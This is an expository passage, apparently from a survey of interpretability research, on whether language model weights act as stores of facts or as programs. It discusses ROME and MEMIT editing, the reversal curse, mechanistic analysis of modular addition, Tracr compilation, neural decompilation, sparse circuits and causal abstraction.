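Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP block as an associative memory, like the small matrix with two stored pairs. The key is the whole list of hidden activations that this matrix receives, whereas Geva and colleagues assign a separate key to each hidden unit. To make the matrix W return a new value v\* for the key k\*, ROME replaces it with

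Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired output, v\*, and the current output, Wk\*. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*. The update is a single outer product, so its rows are all multiples of one vector, which makes it a rank-one matrix.

The matrix C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, describes which keys occur in ordinary text. The edit uses the inverse of C to change the weights less along directions that common keys use. For example, suppose one output number has to rise by 2 for the key (1, 1). If C treats both directions alike, the edit adds 1 to each of the two weights involved. If C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, because ordinary keys use the first direction much more, the edit adds 0.2 to the first weight and 1.8 to the second. Both edits raise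 the output by 2 for the key (1, 1), but the second changes the outputs for common keys less.

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes k\* by running the model on "The Space Needle" after various random openings and averaging the hidden activations at the last token of the name. It then uses gradient descent to search for v\*, a vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. ROME then applies the formula once, using k\* and v\*. The researchers don't need to know how the model encodes Paris, because the search finds a vector that the later layers turn into that word.

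Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements from a dataset they built, CounterFact. After each of 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, they checked whether the model rated the new answer above the old one. It did so in nearly all cases for the edited prompt and in 96.4% for reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, it favoured the right answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer installed the new answer every time, but the model then favoured the right answer for similar subjects in only 40.4% of cases. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It still made its earlier mistake of describing Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer.

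This kind of edit is also easy to detect. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of the update to identify the edited layer.

### Editable here, stored here

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle layers as confirmation that the facts were stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, knew. For each fact, they edited the model at several layers and compared the success of each edit with the effect that causal tracing had found at that layer. If edits work best where a fact is stored, the two should be positively correlated. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results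 raised this to 94.8%.

ROME achieved, on average, more than 96% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing still explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation when Hase and colleagues measured success on reworded prompts, or when they used other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or reinforcing a known fact.

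The near-uniform success also undermines the inference that a fact is stored wherever it can be edited. Causal tracing placed many facts in layers 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 changed the model's answers. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together push the answer towards "Seattle" with a strength of 5. An edit at layer 6 that leads to a push of 8 towards "Paris" changes the answer without changing any weights in those layers. (This simplifies, since the output of later layers also depends on what earlier ones add.) The edit shows that layer 6 can supply an answer that the rest of the network will use. But the information about Paris came from the researchers, who computed v\* to produce that answer, so the edit's success gives no evidence of where the information about Seattle was stored or whether it is still there.

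Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP block could hold any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues explain their result similarly: many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. They conclude that tracing and editing reveal different things: tracing shows where activations carry the information during a forward pass, while editing shows where changing the weights will alter the answer. On average over many facts, edits in Meng and colleagues' experiments did generalise best in the layers that tracing had picked out. Tracing is therefore a reasonable guide to the region where edits tend to work, but a very poor guide to the best layer for a particular fact.

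Erasing a fact by training a layer would not show that the layer stored it either. Training that lowers the probability of "Seattle" may add a signal against the word and leave the original signal in place. It would be better evidence if removing the layer's existing contribution, without optimising for any new answer, eliminated the fact from all its uses and left other facts intact.

Some researchers now skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME at a software package's default layer.

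### Editing thousands of facts

ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT can change thousands together, by choosing the weight change Δ that minimises

λ₁‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The first term measures how far the edited matrix's outputs for the new keys K are from the new values V. The second measures how far its outputs for a sample of existing keys K₀ are from their existing values V₀. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms.

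In practice, corrections arrive one after another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits in sequence to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method that confines changes to directions the existing keys don't use, both failed after about 2,000 edits. The models lost the edited facts and much of their general language ability. Editing remained effective even at 10,000 edits when they were applied as a single batch.

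When applied repeatedly, MEMIT protects the original pairs but not the earlier edits, and the worst-case size of the accumulated change grows in proportion to the number of edits. This size grows only logarithmically in methods that also protect earlier edits. Liu, Liu and colleagues derive an update that, after every edit, gives the same weights as making all the edits so far in one batch, apart from rounding errors. The update rules therefore cause the collapse at 2,000 edits, since the same weights can hold at least 10,000.

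These tests count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined what else changes. In one example, the edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Edited models completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Even when the sentence used for the edit said that her language was not English, the models then said that it was. All nine methods tested failed on negation on all four datasets. They also did much worse when the models were asked whether the new statement was true or false.

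Liu, Xu and colleagues suspect that the edit links a name to a word and that the words between them hardly matter. This is likely, because the search for v\* rewards the model for outputting "English" and never for omitting it. But language models can have trouble with "not" even without an edit, so the strongest comparison would be with facts the same models learned in ordinary training.

Edits also often fail to carry over to implied facts. A person who came to believe that the Space Needle is in Paris would conclude that it is in France and that visitors pay in euros. Liu, Xu and colleagues cite work from 2025 which found that edited models often fail when an answer takes several such steps. They also cite a study in which carefully built prompts made edited models return to the original answer. This suggests the old fact was still in the weights and the edit had only overridden it.

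Some researchers therefore implant facts by training on text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares AlphaEdit with prompting and with fine-tuning on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that reinforce the new fact. The facts it tests have several parts and are too complex for a single-sentence edit.

### Facts that work in one direction

Meng and colleagues note that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says about Seattle's iconic landmark, so altering both takes two edits. Ordinary training has the same limitation. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. Given the description, the largest model produced the right name 96.7% of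 the time. For other facts, the training sentences put the name first, and the model never produced the right name from the description. It gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

In a second experiment, Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child in only 33%. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data. Grosse and colleagues also found an effect of phrase order using influence functions, which supports the result.

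The small matrix W shows how a fact can be in the weights and still be available in only one direction. W returns v₁ for k₁, and a person can recover k₁ by solving Wk = v₁. But a forward pass only multiplies by W and never solves for the input. The reverse fact is therefore present on the store reading, but on the program reading the network has no operation that retrieves it.

Later work has qualified the result in several ways:

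- Berglund and colleagues themselves found that a model can reverse a statement that appears in its prompt. The failure concerns facts learned in training, so the model doesn't lack the general ability to infer "B is A" from "A is B".
- The training objective matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in a text, and 0% for Llama, which learned to predict the next token.
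- Changes to the data can help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also train on text in reverse order, with names left intact, and report far better results on reversal tasks. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to break the curse in ordinary next-token models by changing only the training data.
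- Not every reversal is valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B is a fair test only if the relation has a proper inverse, as "parent of" has "child of".

A model that answers in both directions might store one fact that serves both questions, or two facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models trained to fill in hidden words, which sometimes included the name that the reverse question asks for. On the invented celebrities, this training raised reversal accuracy from near zero to 86.4% in one kind of model and 45.0% in another. When the researchers never hid that name, accuracy fell to zero, so the models could answer the reverse question only if training had made them predict in that direction.

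Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse and found that the two remained far apart. A linear probe also found no consistent step from a fact to its reverse that differed from the steps to certain other facts. These results fit a model that stores the fact and its reverse as two separate entries better than one that stores them as a single shared statement. The evidence about the weights is indirect, because the study measured activations and the probe could have missed a nonlinear relation.

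The reversal curse and the failed edits are evidence that weights don't store facts as statements in Winograd's sense, which a system can use for any purpose. They fit better with many one-way associations, each leading from certain cues to certain continuations. Such an association could be described as either an entry in a one-way table or a small procedure, so the results don't settle whether the weights are better read as a store or a program. They do suggest that a correct answer to one question is weak evidence that the model holds a general belief. A model can use a fact much more flexibly when it is in the prompt, and so in the activations, than when it is only in the weights.

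### From a description to a procedure

A description of a procedure, such as a recipe or a computer program, poses the problem of use in a sharper form. A model could learn to recite the program without being able to run it. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested whether training on an instruction can make a model carry it out. (Backprop is short for backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients.)

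One of their invented functions, Blaankle, doubles a number and returns its absolute value, so Blaankle of −3 is 6. The test gives the model the name and the number but not the code. The researchers use two training losses:

L_decl = −log p(s | c) and L_exec = −log p(y | c, x)

Here, s is the text of the instruction, c is a prompt that identifies it, x is an input and y is the correct result. The first loss rewards the model only for reproducing the code, while the second rewards it for giving the right result.

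In the main experiment, the model first learns 100 functions with both losses, seeing their code and 30 worked examples of each. It then sees only the code of 100 new functions. Cook and colleagues call this order proactive, and they test the model on the new functions, for which it has seen no examples. In the retroactive order, the model first reads the code of all 200 functions and then practises running only the first 100.

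After the proactive training, Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, gave the right result for the new functions 37% of the time. It scored zero before training, since the functions were invented, and at or near zero after either stage alone. One piece of code in the second stage was as effective as up to 100 examples of the function being run. Cook and colleagues gave the comparison model the same first stage, so the figure of 100 doesn't count the training needed to teach a model to learn from instructions at all.

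The method also worked outside arithmetic. Models learned to write sentences that obeyed invented grammars after seeing only the grammars' rules. One version of GPT-4o learned invented ciphers, which shift letters along the alphabet, from their code. Another learned them from examples in which some shifts were much more common than others. The model trained on examples did worse on the rare shifts, while the one trained on code was less affected by the size of the shift. Training on both gave the best results.

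The procedures remained unreliable. The models did better when the code was in the prompt. They also learned less from descriptions in ordinary English than from code, though the gap narrowed in larger models. Presenting each instruction under varied prompts was essential. Only GPT-4o, the largest model tested, could combine two separately learned functions without writing out the steps.

These results are consistent with the reversal curse, because a function's name comes before its code in training and the test also begins with the name, so the model only has to recall the two in the order it learned them. In a related experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions of the form "Answer with X when you see Y", alongside examples of other such instructions in use. The models then answered Y with X less than 7% of the time, compared with more than 80% when the instructions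 put Y first.

Cook and colleagues describe the training as compiling an instruction into the weights. They compare it to partial evaluation, in which a programmer specialises a general interpreter to one program, so that the program's text is no longer needed. The accuracy figures alone don't establish this, because a model that writes out its reasoning may first recall the code and then follow it like any other text in its context. In that case, the weights store a description, and execution depends on activations. Models also got some answers right without writing any steps, though less often, which shows that they can carry out the procedure within the forward pass. Even then, the network might retrieve the stored steps internally and apply a general skill to them, or it might have acquired a separate mechanism for Blaankle. Both would produce the same answers, so distinguishing them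 requires examining the network's circuits.

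## Algorithms in weights: reverse engineering, compiling and decompiling

The best-known learned procedure that researchers have traced through a network's weights is a small transformer's method for addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The one-layer network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores every possible answer, and the highest-scoring one is its output. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

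### Addition as rotation

A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was too large. The network turns each number into an angle instead. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, and does the same for b. It then combines them using two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

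sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c, it computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

If c is correct, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so the angle is zero or a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn doesn't change a sine or cosine.

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. For 100 + 20 with k = 14, the correct answer, 7, scores 1, but 15 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to almost exactly one turn. The network therefore adds the cosines for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 7 scores 5, 15 scores about 1.4, and no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

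### Finding the algorithm in the weights

Nanda and colleagues started with the table that assigns a vector to each input number and applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. An arbitrary table would need waves of all 56 possible frequencies, but this one had significant content at only six, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those.

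They then multiplied together the two weight matrices that lead from the MLP's hidden units to the scores. This loses nothing, since there is no nonlinear step between them. The product consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of its size. The ten waves pick out ten directions in the hidden activations, and the algorithm predicts what the network should compute along each one. For the cosine at frequency 14, the researchers measured

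44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

which is close to 44 times the first identity.

The network could have contained these waves without relying on them, so Nanda and colleagues tested this with ablations. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the hidden activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

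This is unusually good evidence for reading weights as a program. The description covers every possible input, and changing the parts it mentions has the effect it predicts. It is also slightly idealised, since the network does better when the ablation removes whatever the description leaves out. (Other networks solve the same task with a different algorithm, known as the "pizza", and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that one network can run several algorithms in parallel.)

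### From a table to a procedure

The same network first learned something closer to a table. During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it learned the answers to the training pairs but did badly on all others. The rotation algorithm gradually formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, though accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy rose to nearly 100% only between about passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Researchers call this late jump in accuracy "grokking".

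Nanda and colleagues detected the hidden change by removing the five frequencies at each stage of training and measuring the loss on the training pairs. Early on, the removal raised the loss only a little, because the network was recalling memorised answers, but later it raised the loss more and more. For thousands of passes, the weights held both memorised answers and a working procedure, and a test on the training pairs alone would not have revealed the procedure. Without weight decay or some other pressure towards small weights, the networks memorised the training pairs and never generalised.

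### Compiling a program into a transformer

Nanda and colleagues had no independent record of the algorithm to check their account against. Tracr, a compiler described by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), makes such checks possible. It translates a written program into the weights of a transformer, which gives researchers networks whose program they already know.

The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. Select and aggregate operations choose positions and average their values, as an attention head does. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program first marks each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks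 up to each position.

Tracr lists the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take. It translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention head from a library of hand-designed parts, then assigns the parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the vectors that pass between layers. In the example, these vectors have 14 dimensions: 12 for the input and one each for the mark and the running share. Finally, Tracr fills in the weight matrices. Some of its MLP blocks are lookup tables, so even weights compiled from a written program contain some stored information.

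Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that their attention is all-or-nothing and that they contain only the parts the program needs. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the variables into fewer dimensions. They kept all other weights fixed and penalised departures from the original model's output at each layer. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity of its layer outputs to the original's stayed at about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The original marked each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, but the compressed model seems to have encoded the position as the size of a single number. So even a small amount of gradient descent, under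 a penalty meant to preserve the program, changed how the network carried it out. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

### Recovering programs from weights

Because Tracr can produce any number of programs with matching weights, it can supply training data for a decompiler. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the RASP program from the compiled weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced behaved the same as the originals. The second figure is higher because different programs can compute the same function. The result depends on what Thurnherr and Riesen call the simple form of Tracr's weights, so it doesn't show that the decompiler would work on trained networks.

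*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method for translating trained recurrent networks into Python code. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time, applies the same weights at each step, and carries information between steps in a set of activations called the hidden state. MIPS looks for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly in tests, then simplifies its weights. This is possible because many settings of the weights give the same function, and training picks one more or less at random. Next, MIPS groups the hidden states into clusters and tries to read each cluster as a set of bits or whole numbers. If that succeeds, tables can describe everything the network does, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables and writes those formulas in Python.

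For the addition of binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the output digit and the carry. At each step, the recovered Python program takes two input digits and the carry. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and it sets the new carry to 1 if at least two are. Adding 1 and 1 with a carry of 1 therefore gives the digit 1 and another carry. The network learned this algorithm, which computer engineers call a "ripple-carry adder", without being given it. The researchers proved that the program adds binary numbers of any length correctly, but the proof applies to the network only as long as its continuous activations stay close to the four clusters.

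MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had discarded any task that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in the other 30 the network had a solution but MIPS failed to extract it. Sometimes noise blurred the clusters. In tasks such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the networks represented information with continuous quantities, so there were no clusters to find.

The simplification step also affects the form of the recovered program. For a network that adds the last five numbers, MIPS with simplification produced a program that keeps them in five variables and adds them. Without simplification, the program had five entangled update rules with constants such as 190 and 480.

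### Decompiling trained transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) prove in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that a class of ordinary transformers can be rewritten exactly as programs in a version of RASP. The proof assumes that the step in each layer that rescales the activations can be replaced by a linear operation. The resulting program explains little by itself because it has a separate variable for every path through the network. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the program had 16,201,616 lines.

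Huang and colleagues deleted every part of the program that made little difference to its output, which left three lines. These lines compute each character's share of the string and pick the largest. A model trained to sort numbers turned out to select the smallest number larger than the one it had just output.

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if a short program matched the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

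| Tasks | Works on longer inputs? | Models | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

The pattern supports the idea that models which handle longer inputs often do so by running a short program. The researchers suspect the others rely on heuristics that happen to work at training lengths. But the numbers are small, and a program can meet the 90% standard while disagreeing with the model on one input in ten.

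### A hash function built by hand

The trading firm Jane Street released a neural network as a puzzle, with all its weights. The weights are clearly a program, because someone designed them as one. The network takes text as input and returns 0 for nearly every input. It has about 2,500 linear layers, and all its weights are whole numbers, so Alex, the student whose solution Jane Street's blog post describes, could see at once that nobody had trained it.

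He worked out the end of the network from its weights. The last two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 fixed targets. For a number v and a target x, they compute

relu(v − x − 1) − 2 relu(v − x) + relu(v − x + 1)

If v equals x, the terms are 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 1. For any other whole number v, they add up to 0. For example, if v is x + 2, the terms are 1, −4 and 3. The network then adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is positive only if all 16 numbers match.

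The rest was much harder. Alex reduced about two million units to 75,000 by merging those that only passed values along, but his solvers still couldn't find an input that gave a nonzero output. He then noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times and guessed that the network computed a hash function, which turns text into a short code that is hard to reverse. He compared the network's activations with the output of several common hash functions and found that they matched MD5.

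However, the network's hashes didn't match MD5's for inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex linked the variables of MD5 to groups of units and traced the error to the first seven layers, which store the length of the input in four bytes. A byte holds at most 255, so a length of 384 bits should appear as 128, 1, 0, 0, meaning 128 + 1 × 256. The network stored 384, 0, 0, 0 instead. Jane Street told him that this was a mistake. He solved the puzzle by trying words from a large list until he found a pair of English words whose hash matched the 16 targets.

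In this network, certain weights contain a bug in a literal sense, because there is an intended program for them to depart from. The network also has an obvious division between instructions and data: most of the weights compute the hash, while the constant offsets near the end hold the targets. But even with exact weights and a clean design, Alex identified the program by guessing it and testing the guess, not by reading it off layer by layer. (Whether language models can write weights in this way is a separate question.)

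### A program inside a block of weights

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) gives a theoretical construction in which a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly can store an arbitrary program as data. One block of its weights holds the program as a string of bits, and other weights read the string and run it.

All the nonzero weights in the block have the same value, δ, so only their positions carry information. For example, three nonzero weights can be placed in a four-by-four block in 560 ways. That is enough to give each of the 512 nine-bit strings its own pattern, so each nonzero weight carries three bits. Larger blocks have more positions, so each nonzero weight carries more bits.

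To read the block B, the network keeps two counters in its activations. The vector c has a 1 at the current column and r has a 1 at the current row, with zeros elsewhere. The network computes

relu(Bc + δr − δ1)

where **1** is a vector of ones, and adds up the entries of the result. Multiplying B by c picks out one column. Subtracting δ from every entry of that column brings each of them to zero or below, except that adding δr restores the entry in the current row. The relu removes the negative values, so the sum is exactly the weight at the current row and column. The counters then move on, and the next pass through the layer reads the next weight.

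Once the network has recovered the string, it places the string in its context, which consists of activations. Other weights act as an interpreter for a universal programming language and run the program on the user's input. Replacing the block changes the program but leaves the reader and the interpreter unchanged. Individual weights in the block have no meaning apart from the code, and changing one produces a different string, which may be a completely different program or not a valid program. A researcher could correctly describe every step of the reader and the interpreter and still not know what the network does.

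EDVAC could treat the same digits in memory as either numbers or instructions, and this network can do something similar. Its reader treats the block as data, and its interpreter then executes the recovered string as instructions. The construction proves that a looped transformer can do this, though ordinary transformers aren't built to.

Musat uses the construction to connect small weights with short programs. Let K be the length of the shortest program for a function. As K grows, the smallest possible sum of absolute weights in a network that computes the function, measured in units of δ, approaches K/log₂K. This suggests why weight decay might favour general procedures over memorised answers, as it did in modular addition. But the theorem doesn't show that training would find weights with this smallest sum, or that any trained network contains such a block.

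### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can also make a network easier to read by restricting its weights during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept over many units or use one unit in many unrelated computations.

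They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every unit outside the circuit was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply. By this test, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary, though Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect check.

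The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit in an early MLP block is active for any opening quotation mark. Another unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

In a circuit for nested lists, the model decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far and checking whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A programmer would have used a counter, which doesn't have this problem. The circuit explains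 the model's error as well as its correct answers, which is stronger evidence for the circuit than a match with correct answers alone.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They examined only three circuits in detail, each chosen because it looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

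To study ordinary dense models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. These preliminary results suggest that readable sparse models can sometimes help explain dense ones.

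### Where the comparison with compiled code fails

Tracr's models are compiled from written programs, so a program recovered from one can be right or wrong about the source. An ordinary trained network has no source program, so a recovered program can only match the network's outputs and intermediate steps to some degree. MIPS's tidy and untidy programs for adding five numbers match the outputs equally well, and the tidy one is better mainly because people can understand it.

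Trained weights also lack discrete instructions. A processor's "add" instruction performs the same operation each time it runs, separately from the instructions around it. In the network for modular addition, no weight or small group of weights is the instruction to apply an identity; hundreds of hidden units each contribute part of it, and the result is only approximately right. *Visualizing Weights* could describe a car detector in terms of a few kinds of connection, but *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

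The most serious difficulty in decompiling large language models is that their behaviour may come from many overlapping rules of thumb. A model that closes a bracket might rely partly on an average over the text, partly on the last few tokens and partly on a memorised phrase. Each contributes to the next token's score, and which one decides the outcome varies between inputs. A complete program for such a model could be about as long as the weights. Huang and colleagues doubt that whole language models are simple RASP programs, because the training text is so varied. They think parts of the models might be, and point to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

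Failing to find a program in the weights is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Earlier work on multiplication modulo a prime found waves of all frequencies in the weights and suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the earlier analysis used the wrong variables. Modulo 113, every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3. For instance, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113. Multiplying these numbers therefore means adding their exponents. When the analysis uses the exponents, only a few frequencies remain. The network turns multiplication into addition and does the addition by rotation. This supports Olah's argument that reading a program requires knowing what its variables stand for.

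### Is training a compiler?

A defender of the comparison can reply that a trained network does have a source, its training data, and that learning is the compiler. Michaud and colleagues come close to this view when they say that in MIPS the program is learned while the network trains. This view explains why no written program exists and why a language model, whose source is an enormous collection of texts by different people, contains so many overlapping rules.

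A compiler has to preserve the meaning of its source code, which determines what the program should do with every input. Training data don't determine what a network should do with inputs outside the training set. The network for modular addition fitted its training pairs before and after grokking, but it gave the right answers for other pairs only afterwards. Huang and colleagues similarly found that the random starting point of training affects whether a model works on longer inputs, and so whether they can decompile it.

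Learning is closer to what Michaud and colleagues call programming by example, in which a programmer sees only sample inputs and outputs and must find a rule that fits them. Even someone with all the training data has to test the network on new inputs or examine its weights to find out which rule it learned.

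## When several explanations fit the same weights

Examining a network's weights and activations may not show which rule it learned, because several rules can pass the same tests. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out the alternatives. Most of the evidence comes from probes, which test whether information can be decoded from the activations, and interventions, which test whether changing part of the network changes its output.

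### Information that a network doesn't use

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a simple case. Take a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that it writes "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". Add one unit to a middle layer, with an activation of −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and give it no outgoing weights. A probe can now read the subject's gender from this unit without error. But no later part of the network receives the unit's activation, so the enlarged model gives the same output as the original for every input, and changing the unit by hand has no effect. (Of the conditions that philosophers set for a representation, the unit meets the one about information and fails the one about use.)

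A powerful probe can also mislead by memorising the relation it is supposed to find. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) mention several proposed safeguards, such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Researchers never agreed on how much complexity to allow in a probe.

Interventions directly test what a network uses. An ablation can show that a part of the network is necessary for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes testing whether the part is sufficient by copying its activations from one run into another that lacks the relevant information, much as in causal tracing.

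### Swapping one variable

The same kind of copying can test whether a whole algorithm describes the network. The theory behind the test, causal abstraction, starts from an algorithm written as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and a map from the network's states to the values of those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out the strictest version, in which every variable has its own group of units, no unit belongs to two groups, and some units may belong to none.

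In the school method for adding two-digit numbers, the ones digits of 27 + 64 add up to 11, so the carry is 1. The tens digits add up to 8, the carry makes that 9, and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0 and the answer is 29. If we replace the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second, the method gives 81.

To test a network with an interchange intervention, researchers run it on 27 + 64 and 18 + 11 and save the activations. They then rerun it on 27 + 64, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the carry with those from 18 + 11. If the network answers 81, it has behaved as the algorithm predicts.

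Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes it as a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is. Causal abstraction itself is all-or-nothing, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* objects that such a standard can't describe a partly correct explanation.

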